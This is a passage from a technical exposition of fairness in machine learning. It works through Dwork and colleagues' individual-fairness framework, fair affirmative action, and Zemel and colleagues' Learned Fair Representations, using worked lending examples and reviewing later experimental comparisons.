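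Both assumptions matter for the converse. If the score levels were 3 apart, the Earthmover distance would be 2.4, but a gap between two rates cannot exceed 1. Total variation cannot exceed 1 either, so a distance of 3 allows no larger a difference in treatment than a distance of 1. Capping all distances at 1 before computing the Earthmover distance makes the formula exact again. The triangle inequality matters because constraints can combine. If x and z are 0.5 apart but both are within 0.1 of y, their chances can differ by at most 0.2, not 0.5.

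*Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020) treats the largest possible gap as a distance between groups and notes that this distance is closely related to the Wasserstein distance.

### What a small distance does and doesn't guarantee

The theorem gives the largest gap that any Lipschitz classifier can produce between the groups, and a particular classifier may produce a much smaller one. Suppose every member of S scores 60, while half of T scores 50 and the other half 70. If each point of difference in score counts as a distance of 0.02, the Earthmover distance between the groups is 0.2. To produce a gap that large, a classifier has to do something odd, such as accept everyone who scores 60 but only 80% of those who score 50 or 70. A lender whose acceptance rate never falls as the score rises can produce a gap of at most 0.1. If the rate rises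 linearly with the score, there is no gap, because the rate at 60 is the average of the rates at 50 and 70.

The Lipschitz condition does not give statistical parity in the main example. When low and high scorers are at distance 0.1 and both kinds of mistake count equally, the lender's best rule is to give loans to 90% of low scorers and all high scorers. Under this rule, 91% of S and 99% of T get loans, and the gap of 8 points is the largest that the theorem allows.

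A gap of 8 points can also be a large relative difference. When a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns, the same lender accepts only 10% of high scorers, and therefore 1% of S and 9% of T. The gap is still 8 points, but members of T are nine times as likely as members of S to get a loan.

### The gap when the condition limits ratios

D∞, the alternative measure of different treatment, rules out that last result because it compares probabilities by their ratio. At distance 0.1, neither group's loan rate can be more than about 10.5% higher than the other's. The Earthmover distance is still an upper bound on the gap, because any classifier that satisfies the condition with D∞ also satisfies it with total variation. But Dwork and colleagues could not find an exact formula for the largest possible gap under D∞, and they listed this as an open question.

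Later work on privacy narrows it down considerably. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026), in *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy*, restate a bound that they credit to Kairouz and colleagues. For two people at distance d, it implies

$$D_{tv}(Mx,My)\le\frac{e^{d}-1}{e^{d}+1}$$

The right-hand side is at most d/2, so by the pairing argument, the largest gap under D∞ is at most half the Earthmover distance.

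In the lending example the bound is exact because there are only two score levels. At distance 1, for instance, the lender can accept low scorers with probability 27% and high scorers with probability 73%, but it can't make the gap any larger.

| Distance between score levels | Largest gap, total variation | Largest gap, D∞ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 points | 4 points |
| 1 | 80 points | 37 points |
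| 3 | 80 points | 72 points |

In general the bound is not exact. Two people's chances can differ by the full amount only if those chances lie on opposite sides of one half, and this cannot be true of every pair in a large population.

Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018) give a bound in the other direction in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses*, which studies how well a differentially private test can tell which of two distributions a database came from. Since differential privacy is the Lipschitz condition with D∞, databases correspond to people, distributions to groups, and the test's success to the parity gap. They construct a test that achieves a quarter of the Earthmover distance, computed with distances capped at 1.

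The construction starts from the worst classifier under total variation, with probabilities f(x), and replaces them with (1 + f(x))/4. The new probabilities lie between 1/4 and 1/2, so if the difference between two of them is small, their ratio is close to 1. Canonne and colleagues considered only databases, but this step works for any metric. The largest gap under D∞ is therefore between a quarter of the capped Earthmover distance and the whole of it. This answers the open question up to a constant factor. Under D∞ too, the condition guarantees near-parity only when that distance is small. An exact formula for every metric still seems to be missing.

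### When the metric separates the groups

A correlation between group membership and other features can create a gap only if the metric puts people who differ in those features far apart. Suppose the metric for a loan ignores addresses, and the residents of two neighbourhoods have similar finances. The Earthmover distance between the neighbourhoods is then small, so no classifier that satisfies the Lipschitz condition can favour one of them by much, even if its inputs include the address. Dwork and colleagues say the metric can protect an attribute against redlining in this way.

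The theorem holds for any two groups, so a single metric limits the gap between women and men, between old and young, and between groups nobody has thought of protecting. The data owner needs the group labels only to check how large each gap could be, not to build the classifier.

The method's main weakness follows from the same reasoning. If people in S differ from people in T on features that count towards the metric, the Earthmover distance is large and the condition permits a large disparity. In the lending example at distance 1, it permits the whole 80-point gap that an unconstrained lender would produce. Because the condition takes the distances as given, it applies in the same way whether the scores differ because of past discrimination or for some other reason.

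A vendor can exploit this. In the original version of the example, low scorers see the worse of two loan advertisements. Dwork and colleagues imagine a vendor that dislikes S and replaces that advertisement with a hostile message designed to drive customers away. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition, because all 180 low scorers see the same message. Half of them belong to T, so the vendor loses some business it wanted, but those 90 people are only 10% of T, while the 90 low scorers in S are 90% of S.

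Hiding people's identities from the vendor does not help here. The vendor learns only which outcome each person received, but that is enough to choose an unpleasant message for everyone with the worse outcome.

### Forcing parity on every pair

An obvious response is to add statistical parity to the linear program as a further constraint and keep all the others. In the lending example, this leaves the lender with almost nothing to decide. Let l be the chance of a loan for low scorers and h the chance for high scorers. Since people with the same score are at distance 0, these chances apply to both groups, and the parity gap is

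$$|(0.1\,l+0.9\,h)-(0.9\,l+0.1\,h)|=0.8\,|h-l|$$

The gap is zero only if h = l, meaning everybody has the same chance of a loan. If the lender is allowed a gap of up to 4 points, h and l can differ by up to 5 points. These limits apply even at distance 1, where the Lipschitz condition alone would allow the lender's ideal rule.

In Dwork and colleagues' explanation of the collapse, nearly all of S has low scores, so parity requires treating low scorers in S like the average member of T, who has a high score. Low scorers in T are close to low scorers in S, so they must get the same treatment. Low and high scorers in T are then treated alike, which leaves only trivial rules, such as a lottery.

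The collapse happens even if people with the same score differ slightly. If two such people can be up to 0.02 apart, the lender can give members of S a chance of a loan two percentage points higher than it gives members of T with the same score. This lets it separate high from low scorers within T by only 2.5 percentage points, which is still close to a lottery.

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, later proved a related incompatibility for numerical predictions adjusted to reach parity with as little squared error as possible.

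Some experimental evidence suggests that the Earthmover distance predicts how severe the conflict will be. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, describe a doctoral thesis by Zhou, who used the Adult data set to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year and altered the data to bring the groups closer to parity. Individual fairness fell further when the groups' attributes were further apart in Wasserstein distance, and it was more likely to fall when the groups differed in their averages than in their spread. A lottery always achieves both standards, so Wu, Blume and Yeung go too far when they write that very different groups make this impossible. But when the groups are very different, the lender can't satisfy both standards and still distinguish usefully between good and bad borrowers.

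### Fair affirmative action

If parity is required and the groups are far apart, some Lipschitz constraints must be dropped. Dwork and colleagues drop the constraints between members of S and members of T, and keep those within each group. They add that this choice also makes sense if distances across groups are less reliable than distances within them. They call the resulting procedure "fair affirmative action".

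1. Match S to T. Give each person x in S a distribution μ_x over stand-ins from T. Averaged over S, the stand-ins must be spread uniformly over T, up to a tolerance ε. For two people x and x′ in S, μ_x and μ_x′ can differ by at most d(x, x′). Among all matchings of this kind, choose the one with the smallest average distance between people and their stand-ins, and call that average d_EM+L(S, T).
2. Change the vendor's loss function for members of T, so that it includes the losses from the people they stand in for:

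$$L'(y,a)=L(y,a)+\sum_{x\in S}\mu_x(y)\,L(x,a)$$

3. Solve the fairness linear program for T alone, using L′. This gives each y in T a distribution over outcomes, ν_y.
4. Give each x in S the average treatment of x's stand-ins, which is the sum of μ_x(y) ν_y over all y in T.

The first step always has a solution, because the owner can match every member of S uniformly to the whole of T. Other methods don't guarantee a solution. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), which deals with people who change their features to get a better decision, uses a separate randomized classifier for each group. It notes that the parity constraint can be too strict for any solution to exist, and loosens it with an adjustable tolerance.

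In the lending example, suppose high and low scorers are at distance 1, ε = 0, and all mistakes are weighted equally. Each high scorer in S gets a high scorer in T as a stand-in, at distance 0. Because 90% of T has high scores, each low scorer in S gets a high-scoring stand-in with probability 8/9 and a low-scoring one with probability 1/9. The average distance is 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8, the same as the ordinary Earthmover distance.

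In the second step, the loss from accepting a high scorer in T rises from 0 to about 0.1, because that person now stands in for some low scorers in S who will default. The loss from refusing is still about 1, so the lender accepts all high scorers in T, and refuses all low scorers there. The table compares the result with the lender's best rules under the other sets of constraints.

| Chance of a loan | S, low | S, high | T, low | T, high | All of S | All of T |
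|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz condition only | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| Parity and all Lipschitz constraints | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fair affirmative action | 89% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 90% |

Both groups now receive loans at a 90% rate, and the lender can still distinguish between high and low scorers in T. But low scorers in S have an 89% chance of a loan while low scorers in T have no chance, even though the two are identical for the task under the metric.

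Dwork and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.1 that the procedure achieves parity up to ε and satisfies the Lipschitz condition within S and within T. Both guarantees hold because further processing can't increase the difference between two distributions. A member of S draws a stand-in from T and receives the stand-in's treatment. If the stand-ins for S are distributed uniformly over T up to ε, the outcome distributions for S and T differ by at most ε. Similarly, if the stand-in distributions for two members x and x′ of S differ by at most d(x, x′), so do their outcome distributions.

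Proposition 4.2 limits how badly the procedure violates the constraints between the groups. With total variation as D, it says that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in S}\ \max_{y\in T}\Bigl[D_{tv}(Mx,My)-d(x,y)\Bigr]\le d_{EM+L}(S,T)$$

To see why, suppose x's stand-in is z. Since z and y both belong to T, their treatments differ by at most d(z, y), which by the triangle inequality is at most d(x, y) + d(x, z). The difference therefore exceeds d(x, y) by at most d(x, z), the distance from x to its stand-in. Averaging over stand-ins and over S gives the bound. In the example, the worst violation is 8/9 for each low scorer in S and 0 for each high scorer, which averages to exactly 0.8.

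This average is taken over S, so it gives little protection to the people left worse off. Each low scorer in T was as risky as 90 applicants who each had an 89% chance.

The matching step in fair affirmative action prevents a vendor hostile to S from bringing about the self-fulfilling prophecy. If the owner only kept the constraints within each group and required parity, the vendor could do so by choosing a loss function that favours the low scorers in S over the high scorers in S. Because the matching depends on the metric and not on the vendor's wishes, high scorers in S get whatever high scorers in T get.

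The owner can go further and leave out the second step, so that the vendor has no say in how S is treated. Dwork and colleagues suggest this for vendors that know too little about S to have a sensible opinion, or that have a special legal status because of past discrimination. Omitting the step would not change the decisions in the lending example.

### Adjusting the metric

Fair affirmative action accepts the metric but breaks some of its constraints. The owner could instead decide that the metric is wrong. Dwork and colleagues connect this with one philosophy of affirmative action, which holds that test scores and similar measures understate the potential of people who have had fewer resources. One of the strongest members of S should then count as similar to one of the strongest members of T, even if their scores differ. Xu and Strohmer call this "relative similarity" because it compares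 people by their positions within their own groups.

The task is then to find a metric d′ that stays as close as possible to d but makes the Earthmover distance between S and T small. The owner can then run the ordinary linear program with d′, and near-parity follows from the theorem. Dwork and colleagues would mainly change distances between the groups and leave those within each group alone. Some college admissions offices do something similar when they add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged applicants. If T's scores are distributed like S's but five points higher, adding five points to every score in S reduces the Earthmover distance from 0.1 to 0.

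The lending example is harder because the two groups differ in more than their averages. Moving everyone in S up one level puts S's low scorers at the same level as T's high scorers, and S's high scorers above them. A lender can then accept all of S and 90% of T, so a gap of up to 10 points remains, this time in favour of S.

Another adjustment gives exact parity and preserves every distance within each group, but it is absurd. It puts low scorers in S at distance 0 from high scorers in T, and high scorers in S at distance 0 from low scorers in T. The Earthmover distance is then 0, since 90% of each group is at one point and 10% at the other. Yet under the new metric the lender can accept S's 90 bad borrowers and refuse its 10 good ones. A small Earthmover distance is therefore not enough to make an adjustment reasonable. Whether it is reasonable depends largely on how the owner measures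 the closeness of d′ to d, which Dwork and colleagues leave open.

### Overlapping groups

Fair affirmative action matches one protected group with the rest of the population. Most people belong to several groups that might need protection, and Dwork and colleagues leave overlapping groups to future work. If the owner matches women with men and Black applicants with white applicants, a Black woman has two sets of counterparts, whom the classifier may treat differently.

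A classifier can also satisfy parity for sex and race separately but violate it for combinations of the two. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men each make up a quarter of a lender's applicants. If the lender accepts all the Black men and white women and nobody else, its acceptance rate is 50% for both sexes and both races, but it refuses every Black woman.

The owner could treat each combination of attributes as a separate group, since Dwork and colleagues expect groups that don't overlap to be easier to handle. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Wu, Blume and Yeung mention surveys with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. These make 2,520 groups, so a lender with 1,000 applicants would have no one in most of them.

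## Learned fair representations: parity built into the encoding

The linear program and fair affirmative action both require a metric and a complete list of people. Zemel and colleagues object to both requirements. Their method, Learned Fair Representations (LFR), learns an encoding from past data and can apply it to people who were not in those data.

### Two complaints about the earlier framework

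Zemel and colleagues' first complaint is that assuming a metric exists is unrealistic in some settings. They add that the assumption leaves part of the problem unsolved, because defining a fair distance between any two people is already much of the work of making fair decisions. The lending example supports them, because the parity gap there depends heavily on the distance between the two score levels, and the framework gives the data owner no way to choose that distance.

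The second complaint is that the framework doesn't produce a rule that can be applied to new people. The linear program's solution is a list with one entry per person, so it doesn't cover someone who applies later. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that an owner with only a sample of the population must extrapolate to everyone else, and they leave that problem open. Most machine learning methods avoid it by fitting a formula to training data and applying that formula to anyone.

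LFR keeps the division of labour between data owner and vendor. The owner learns the encoding and passes on only the encoded data, on which vendors can run any ordinary learning algorithm. An owner who serves many vendors can't supervise all their decisions, so Zemel and colleagues impose parity on the encoding instead. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, credit Zemel with pioneering what is now its own field, and write that its basic concepts and objectives have not changed since.

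### From people to prototypes

One way to hide group membership is to train two models against each other. An encoder produces a new representation of each person, an adversary predicts the person's group from it, and the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. According to the lecture slides by Pitassi and Zemel (2019), *Approaches to Fair Classification*, this was the initial formulation of the method, but training the two models in turn was unstable. The published method uses a much simpler encoding, for which parity can be written as a short formula.

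The encoding uses K prototypes. A prototype v_k is a point in the same space as people's data, so for a lender it would have an income, a payment history and so on, although no real applicant needs to have those values. LFR assigns person x to prototype k with probability

$$M_k(x)=\frac{e^{-d(x,v_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{-d(x,v_j)}}$$

This formula is called a softmax. Nearer prototypes get larger probabilities, and the probabilities add up to 1. With two prototypes, a person at distance 1 from the first and 2 from the second gets probabilities of 73% and 27%. The K probabilities replace the person's original data.

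The distance is a weighted sum of squared differences between features:

$$d(x,v)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i-v_i)^2$$

A large weight α_i makes feature i important, and a weight of zero removes it. LFR learns the weights together with the prototypes, so nobody has to decide in advance how a missed payment compares with a year of steady employment. Zemel and colleagues present this as a step towards doing without a given metric, but they still fix the form of the distance, and the weights depend on the outcomes recorded in the training data. They answer the second complaint more fully, since the softmax gives an encoding for any x.

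### Three goals in one objective

Let M_k^S be the average of M_k(x) over the members of S in the training data, and M_k^T the average over T. The first term of the objective measures the departure from parity:

$$L_z=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|M_k^S-M_k^T\right|$$

This is twice the total variation distance between the two groups' average assignments. It is zero when a random member of S is as likely to be assigned to each prototype as a random member of T.

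An encoding that treats everyone identically would satisfy parity and be useless, so two other terms reward it for keeping information. The reconstruction term measures how well the prototypes, mixed in proportion to a person's probabilities, reproduce that person's data:

$$L_x=\sum_n\left\|x_n-\hat x_n\right\|^2,\qquad \hat x_n=\sum_k M_k(x_n)\,v_k$$

It preserves features that may be useful to vendors whose purposes the owner doesn't know. The prediction term concerns one particular task, such as predicting repayment. Each prototype has a learned number w_k between 0 and 1, and a person's score is the average of these numbers, weighted by the person's probabilities:

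$$\hat y_n=\sum_k M_k(x_n)\,w_k,\qquad L_y=-\sum_n\bigl[y_n\ln\hat y_n+(1-y_n)\ln(1-\hat y_n)\bigr]$$

Here y_n is 1 if the person repaid and 0 otherwise. Confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 if the person repaid and 2.3 if not.

The full objective is a weighted sum,

$$L=A_z L_z+A_x L_x+A_y L_y$$

and the owner chooses the three weights A. A standard optimization routine then searches for the prototypes, feature weights and numbers w_k that make L small. Unlike the linear program, this search can end at a solution that isn't the best one.

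The printed formulas put the loss terms on different scales. L_z can never exceed 2, while L_x and L_y are sums over everyone in the training data. Zemel and colleagues never set A_z above 10, so parity could add at most 20 to the objective, which is very little next to a sum over tens of thousands of people. Their settings make more sense if L_x and L_y are averages per person, so the calculations below use averages.

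### Why parity carries over to the scores

The parity term doesn't mention scores or decisions, but it controls the average score of each group. For S, that average is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\hat y(x)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\sum_k w_k M_k(x)=\sum_k w_k M_k^S$$

The same calculation for T gives the sum of w_k M_k^T. If M_k^S = M_k^T for every prototype, the two averages are therefore equal.

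The last step moves the average over people inside the sum over prototypes. This works because the score is linear in the probabilities, with the same weights w_k for everybody. If a lender approves everyone above a cutoff, the decision is not linear in the probabilities, so the proof covers the scores but not the approvals.

When parity holds only approximately, the two groups' average scores differ by at most L_z/2, because every w_k lies between 0 and 1. This bound holds for any such w_k, including ones that a vendor fits later for a different task. The strongest reason to build parity into the encoding is that the owner enforces it once, without knowing what vendors want to predict.

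The owner could also draw one prototype for each person and tell the vendor only which one was drawn. Processing can't increase the total variation distance, so any rule the vendor then applies, linear or not, satisfies parity up to L_z/2. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) applies the same bound to learned encodings in general. In the 2013 experiments, however, classifiers received the full list of probabilities, for which the distance between the groups can be much larger.

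### How far nearby people stay close

The softmax resembles the exponential mechanism, but it assigns people to a few learned prototypes instead of to stand-ins from the population. If d were a true metric, the resemblance would bring a fairness guarantee. By the triangle inequality, d(x, v_k) and d(y, v_k) differ by at most d(x, y), so the numerators for x and y differ by a factor of at most e^{d(x,y)}. The same is true of the denominators. Together these give

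$$D_\infty(Mx,My)\le 2\,d(x,y)$$

*Privacy-Compatibility For General Utility Metrics* (2010) proves the same factor of 2 for exponential mechanisms in general. An LFR model with a true metric would therefore satisfy the Lipschitz condition if all distances were doubled.

LFR uses squared distances, which don't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose there is one feature with weight 1, the prototypes are at 0 and 10, and two people are at 4.9 and 5.1. Their chances of getting the prototype at 10 are 12% and 88%, whereas with ordinary distances they would be 45% and 55%.

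Expanding the squared distance in the softmax gives an x² term that is the same for every prototype and cancels, which leaves an exponent linear in x with a slope proportional to v_k. With two prototypes, this is logistic regression, and the curve gets steeper as the prototypes move apart. Pitassi and Zemel write the assignment directly in this linear form in their slides. Using the same smooth mapping for everyone does encourage similar treatment of nearby people, as Zemel and colleagues say, but the objective doesn't limit how steep the mapping can be, so nearby people have no guarantee like the one the Lipschitz condition gives.

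### Separate weights for each group

In the final version of the model, S and T share the prototypes but have separate feature weights. The separate weights are meant to handle cases like the organisation that recruits people with a finance background, although the most talented members of S go into engineering. Zemel and colleagues give a similar example, in which good grades in economics predict success at university in one community and excellence in sports predicts it in another.

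In the recruitment example, separate weights for S and T can produce parity while still favouring talented candidates. Each candidate has two features, one that is 1 for engineers and 0 for everyone else, and one that does the same for finance. One prototype is at (1, 1) and the other is at (0, 0). For S, the weight on engineering is 3 and the weight on finance is 0; for T, the weights are reversed. Engineers from S and financiers from T then have a 95% chance of being assigned to the first prototype, and everybody else has a 5% chance. If half of each group chose finance, parity is exact, and an organisation that hires from the first prototype gets mostly the talented half of both groups. Nobody has to supply a metric if the training data record who turned out to be talented.

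Separate weights also remove what remained of the Lipschitz guarantee. Two people with identical data but different groups can now get quite different encodings, even if d is a true metric within each group. This is desirable in the recruitment example, but whether it is desirable elsewhere depends on the task. Separate weights also make LFR group-aware, so the owner must know each person's group to encode them, although the vendor does not need to know it.

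### The lending example

In the lending example, a low score is coded as 0 and a high score as 1, and there are two prototypes. The number w_k is 0 for the lower prototype and 1 for the upper one, so a person's score is the chance of being assigned to the upper prototype.

Suppose first that the prototypes are at 0 and 1 and both groups have weight 1. Low scorers then have a 27% chance of being mapped to the upper prototype, and high scorers have a 73% chance. Since 90% of S but 10% of T have low scores, the average chance is 31.5% for S and 68.5% for T.

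As long as the groups share their weights, exact parity causes the same collapse as adding parity to the linear program, and low and high scorers get equal chances. The softmax reaches exact parity only with a weight of zero or two prototypes in the same place, and either one splits everyone 50/50. The best remaining prediction is a score of 0.82 for everyone, the overall repayment rate, which raises the average prediction loss from 0.31 to 0.47. With A_y = 1 and A_x = 0.01, the collapsed encoding still has a lower total loss than the uncollapsed one once A_z is above about 0.21.

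Giving each group its own weight can solve this problem. For example, the prototypes could be at −1.5 and 0.5, with a weight of about 0.63 for S and 0.25 for T. Someone at −0.5, halfway between the prototypes, would be split 50/50 whatever the weight. Both actual score levels are above that point, so a larger weight assigns people more strongly to the upper prototype, and the larger weight for S makes up for its lower scores.

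| Encoding | S, low | S, high | T, low | T, high | All of S | All of T | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes at 0 and 1, shared weight 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.315 | 0.685 | 0.31 |
| Exact parity, shared weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Prototypes at −1.5 and 0.5, weights 0.63 and 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
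| Prototypes at −1.01 and 0.99, weights 72 and 2.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

The first six columns of numbers give the chance of being assigned to the upper prototype. In the third row, both groups average about 0.80, and high scorers are still 20 points ahead of low scorers within each group. But low scorers in S get 0.78 and those in T get 0.62, although none of them would repay. The same kind of gap is larger under fair affirmative action, where the chances are 89% and 0%.

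The encoding in the fourth row keeps parity and predicts almost as well as the unfair encoding in the first row. A lender who refused everyone assigned to the lower prototype would turn away about 48 people on average, 5 from S and 43 from T, and nearly all of them would have defaulted. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the lender's expected loss is about 132, compared with 180 for lending to everyone and 80 for fair affirmative action.

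However, the weight of 72 makes this encoding extremely sensitive to small differences in score, and the objective does not penalize this sensitivity. A member of S whose score was −0.02 instead of 0 would have a 5% chance of being assigned to the upper prototype instead of 95%.

### The experiments of 2013

Zemel and colleagues tested LFR on three data sets.

| Data set | People | What the classifier predicts | Protected attribute |
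|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| Heritage Health | 147,473 | Any days in hospital during the year | Age (over 65) |

The groups' base rates differ in at least the Adult and German credit datasets. *iFair* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) reports base rates of 12% for women and 31% for men in a slightly larger version of Adult, and 67% and 72% for the two age groups in German credit. A perfect predictor would therefore have a parity gap of 19 percentage points on that version of Adult.

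The comparison included three other methods. Ordinary logistic regression, with no attempt at fairness, was a baseline. Kamiran and Calders' method changes labels in the training data until both groups have the same share of favourable ones, starting with the unfavourable labels in the protected group that look most doubtful. It then trains a simple classifier on the altered data. The method by Kamishima and colleagues adds a penalty to logistic regression for predictions that carry information about the group.

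To tune LFR, Zemel and colleagues fixed A_x at 0.01 and tried values from 0.1 to 10 for A_y and A_z, as well as A_z = 0. They selected models on separate validation data by two criteria, the least discrimination and the largest difference between accuracy and discrimination.

The formulas for discrimination and accuracy in "Learning Fair Representations" use scores, not yes-or-no decisions. Discrimination is the difference between the average scores of the two groups, S and T. Accuracy is 1 minus the average difference between score and truth, so a score of 0.7 for someone who repays counts as 70% correct. However, the paper's text describes discrimination as a difference in the proportion of positive classifications, which would be the parity gap. The score difference and the parity gap can differ. If everyone in S scores 0.6 while T is split evenly between 0.3 and 0.9, the average scores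 are equal, but a cutoff of 0.5 accepts all of S and half of T.

In Zemel and colleagues' experiments, LFR reached very low discrimination with fairly high accuracy on all three data sets and under both selection rules. The relabelling method did well on Adult but much worse on the larger Health data, and penalised logistic regression was more consistent but didn't match LFR overall. LFR's results surprised Zemel and colleagues because the method never penalises discrimination in the scores directly. The results are less surprising given the proof that discrimination measured on linear scores can't exceed L_z/2, which means the parity term comes close to penalising it directly.

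They also checked how well the encoding hides group membership. On Adult, the average assignments of women and men to any prototype differed by at most 0.0027, and the figures for the other data sets were similar. The amount of discrimination this allows grows with the number of prototypes. The groups' average scores could differ by at most 1.35 points with 10 prototypes and 6.75 points with 50.

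Zemel and colleagues conclude from such small differences that learning someone's prototype barely changes the probability that they belong to S. That is true on average but can fail for rare prototypes. If 0.27% of women and no men were assigned to a prototype, it would fit the reported figure, but everyone assigned to it would be a woman.

The model could weight features differently for each group, and the learned weights did differ. On the Adult dataset, the weight for "never married" differed most between women and men, and was larger for women.

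### The consistency score

To measure individual fairness without a given metric, Zemel and colleagues introduced the consistency score. It compares each person's score with the scores of the k people whose data are most similar, and a value near 1 means that neighbours get similar scores. As printed, the formula subtracts the sum of the neighbours' scores from the person's own score, when it should subtract their average. Suppose k is 10 and everyone scores 0.8. The sum is 8, and the printed formula gives a consistency of 0.28 for a rule that treats everybody identically. The corrected version is

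$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat y_n-\frac1k\sum_{j\in kNN(x_n)}\hat y_j\right|$$

where kNN(x_n) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of person n. For the rule in the example, it gives 1.

Lahoti and colleagues also mention fixing a minor bug in the formula, but their version differs slightly from the one above. They take the absolute difference between a person's score and each neighbour's, then average those differences. If a person who scores 0.5 has two neighbours at 0.3 and 0.7, the version above gives a difference of 0, while theirs gives 0.2. The two versions always agree for yes-or-no decisions. Lahoti and colleagues also leave out the protected attributes when they look for neighbours.

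Among the models selected for low discrimination, LFR had the highest consistency of the four methods on all three data sets. Zemel and colleagues attribute this to the reconstruction term, which rewards encodings that keep information about people's data.

### Later tests of LFR

Later papers have compared LFR with newer methods, with mixed results. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) tested LFR, using 50 prototypes and the original training and test split, against a new method that replaces prototypes with a more flexible encoding learned by a neural network. Zemel and Swersky worked on both this paper and the one that introduced LFR. On Adult, LFR had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination, although a non-linear classifier could recover some information about the protected attribute from LFR's encoding. On German credit, LFR discriminated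 more than the new method.

The Health data were a poor test. Only 15% of the patients went to hospital, and Louizos and colleagues report that every classifier seemed to predict "no hospital" for everyone, which gives perfect parity and about 85% accuracy. This may also explain some of LFR's success on these data in 2013.

Louizos and colleagues computed discrimination from both decisions and probabilities, whereas Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, used only decisions. They returned to the idea of training an encoder against an adversary, and compared their method with LFR on Adult and on the records of about 100,000 hospital patients, where the task was to predict readmission and the protected attribute was race. For each method, they tried 100 random settings on each of five random splits of the data, then picked the best model for each of many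 weights on discrimination, ranging from zero to three times the weight on accuracy.

Edwards and Storkey's adversarial method did better than LFR on average at every exchange rate. The difference was statistically significant for most rates on Adult, and for rates up to about 2 on the hospital data. LFR often got stuck during training and was sensitive to its settings and starting point, though it gave good results after enough attempts. Edwards and Storkey also point out that prototypes suit some data badly. For instance, LFR would have to reconstruct a photograph as a blend of a few template photographs.

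Lahoti and colleagues argue that an objective combining accuracy, parity and individual fairness has too many competing goals, and their own method, iFair, drops the parity term. Like LFR, iFair learns prototypes, but it tries to preserve the distances between people, measured without the protected attributes. On small artificial data sets of 100 points, iFair was better in accuracy and consistency, and LFR was better in statistical parity. This is roughly what one would expect from the two objectives, especially since Lahoti and colleagues tuned both methods for the best consistency. On three real data sets, including Adult and German credit, both methods combined consistency and predictive quality better than the other baselines, with iFair ahead. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) reports a similar pattern for a variant of LFR, which gave both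 groups favourable predictions at nearly equal rates but made quite a few errors.

### Using the encoding for a new task

Vendors would use the encoding for tasks the owner never considered, so Zemel and colleagues also tested it on a task not used in training. They removed age from the Adult data and trained LFR with income as the outcome and gender as the protected attribute. They then used a linear predictor to predict age from the resulting probabilities M_k(x). Accuracy was less than 7% lower, and discrimination more than 97% lower, than with a linear predictor that used the original features.

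The fall in discrimination follows almost directly from the parity proof, which covers any linear predictor, whatever it predicts. The small loss of accuracy is more informative, because the proof does not guarantee that the encoding keeps the information useful for a new task. The encoding retained much of the information about age in the other features, even though it was trained with income as the outcome, but this result comes from only one new task on one data set.

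*Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) repeated this kind of test with several later methods and many new tasks. The methods could usually trade some accuracy for more fairness. On a version of the Heritage Health data, however, when the new label was only weakly related to the one used in training, predictions from the encoding meant to be fair could have a larger parity gap than predictions from the original data.

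## Who decides which people are similar

In the lending example, a distance of 0.1 between low and high scorers limits the parity gap to 8 points, while a distance of 1 allows a gap of up to 80. Whoever sets the distance therefore has much influence over the permitted gap. Dwork and colleagues want a public body to set it. Zemel and colleagues let an algorithm learn feature weights from past data.

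### A public metric

Ideally, the metric would reflect how similar people truly are for a given task. Where nobody knows the truth, Dwork and colleagues would settle for the best approximation that society can agree on. They expect a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one. The metric would be public, and people could keep criticising and revising it.

"Fairness Through Awareness" argues that many institutions already use metrics without publishing them. A lender that relies on credit scores is in effect treating people with equal scores as alike. Another starting point the paper mentions is AALIM, a cardiology project that found past patients similar to a new one so that a doctor could see what other doctors had concluded. But AALIM didn't supply the distances that the Lipschitz condition needs.

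"Fairness Through Awareness" sketches two ways to build a similarity metric. The first draws on metric labeling, a known problem in computer science. The owner uses machine learning to build a metric for group T alone, then uses human knowledge to match each member of group S with a comparable member of T. Each member of S takes on the distances of their match. In the recruitment example, the most talented members of S go into engineering and those of T into finance, so someone who knew both customs would match S's engineers with T's financiers.

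The other way is to ask a panel of experts for the distances between some pairs of people and estimate the rest. Let d* be the right metric and d the estimate. Dwork and colleagues ask how many questions it would take to ensure that neither is ever more than C times the other:

$$\tfrac{1}{C}\,d^*(x,y)\ \le\ d(x,y)\ \le\ C\,d^*(x,y)\quad\text{for every pair of people}$$

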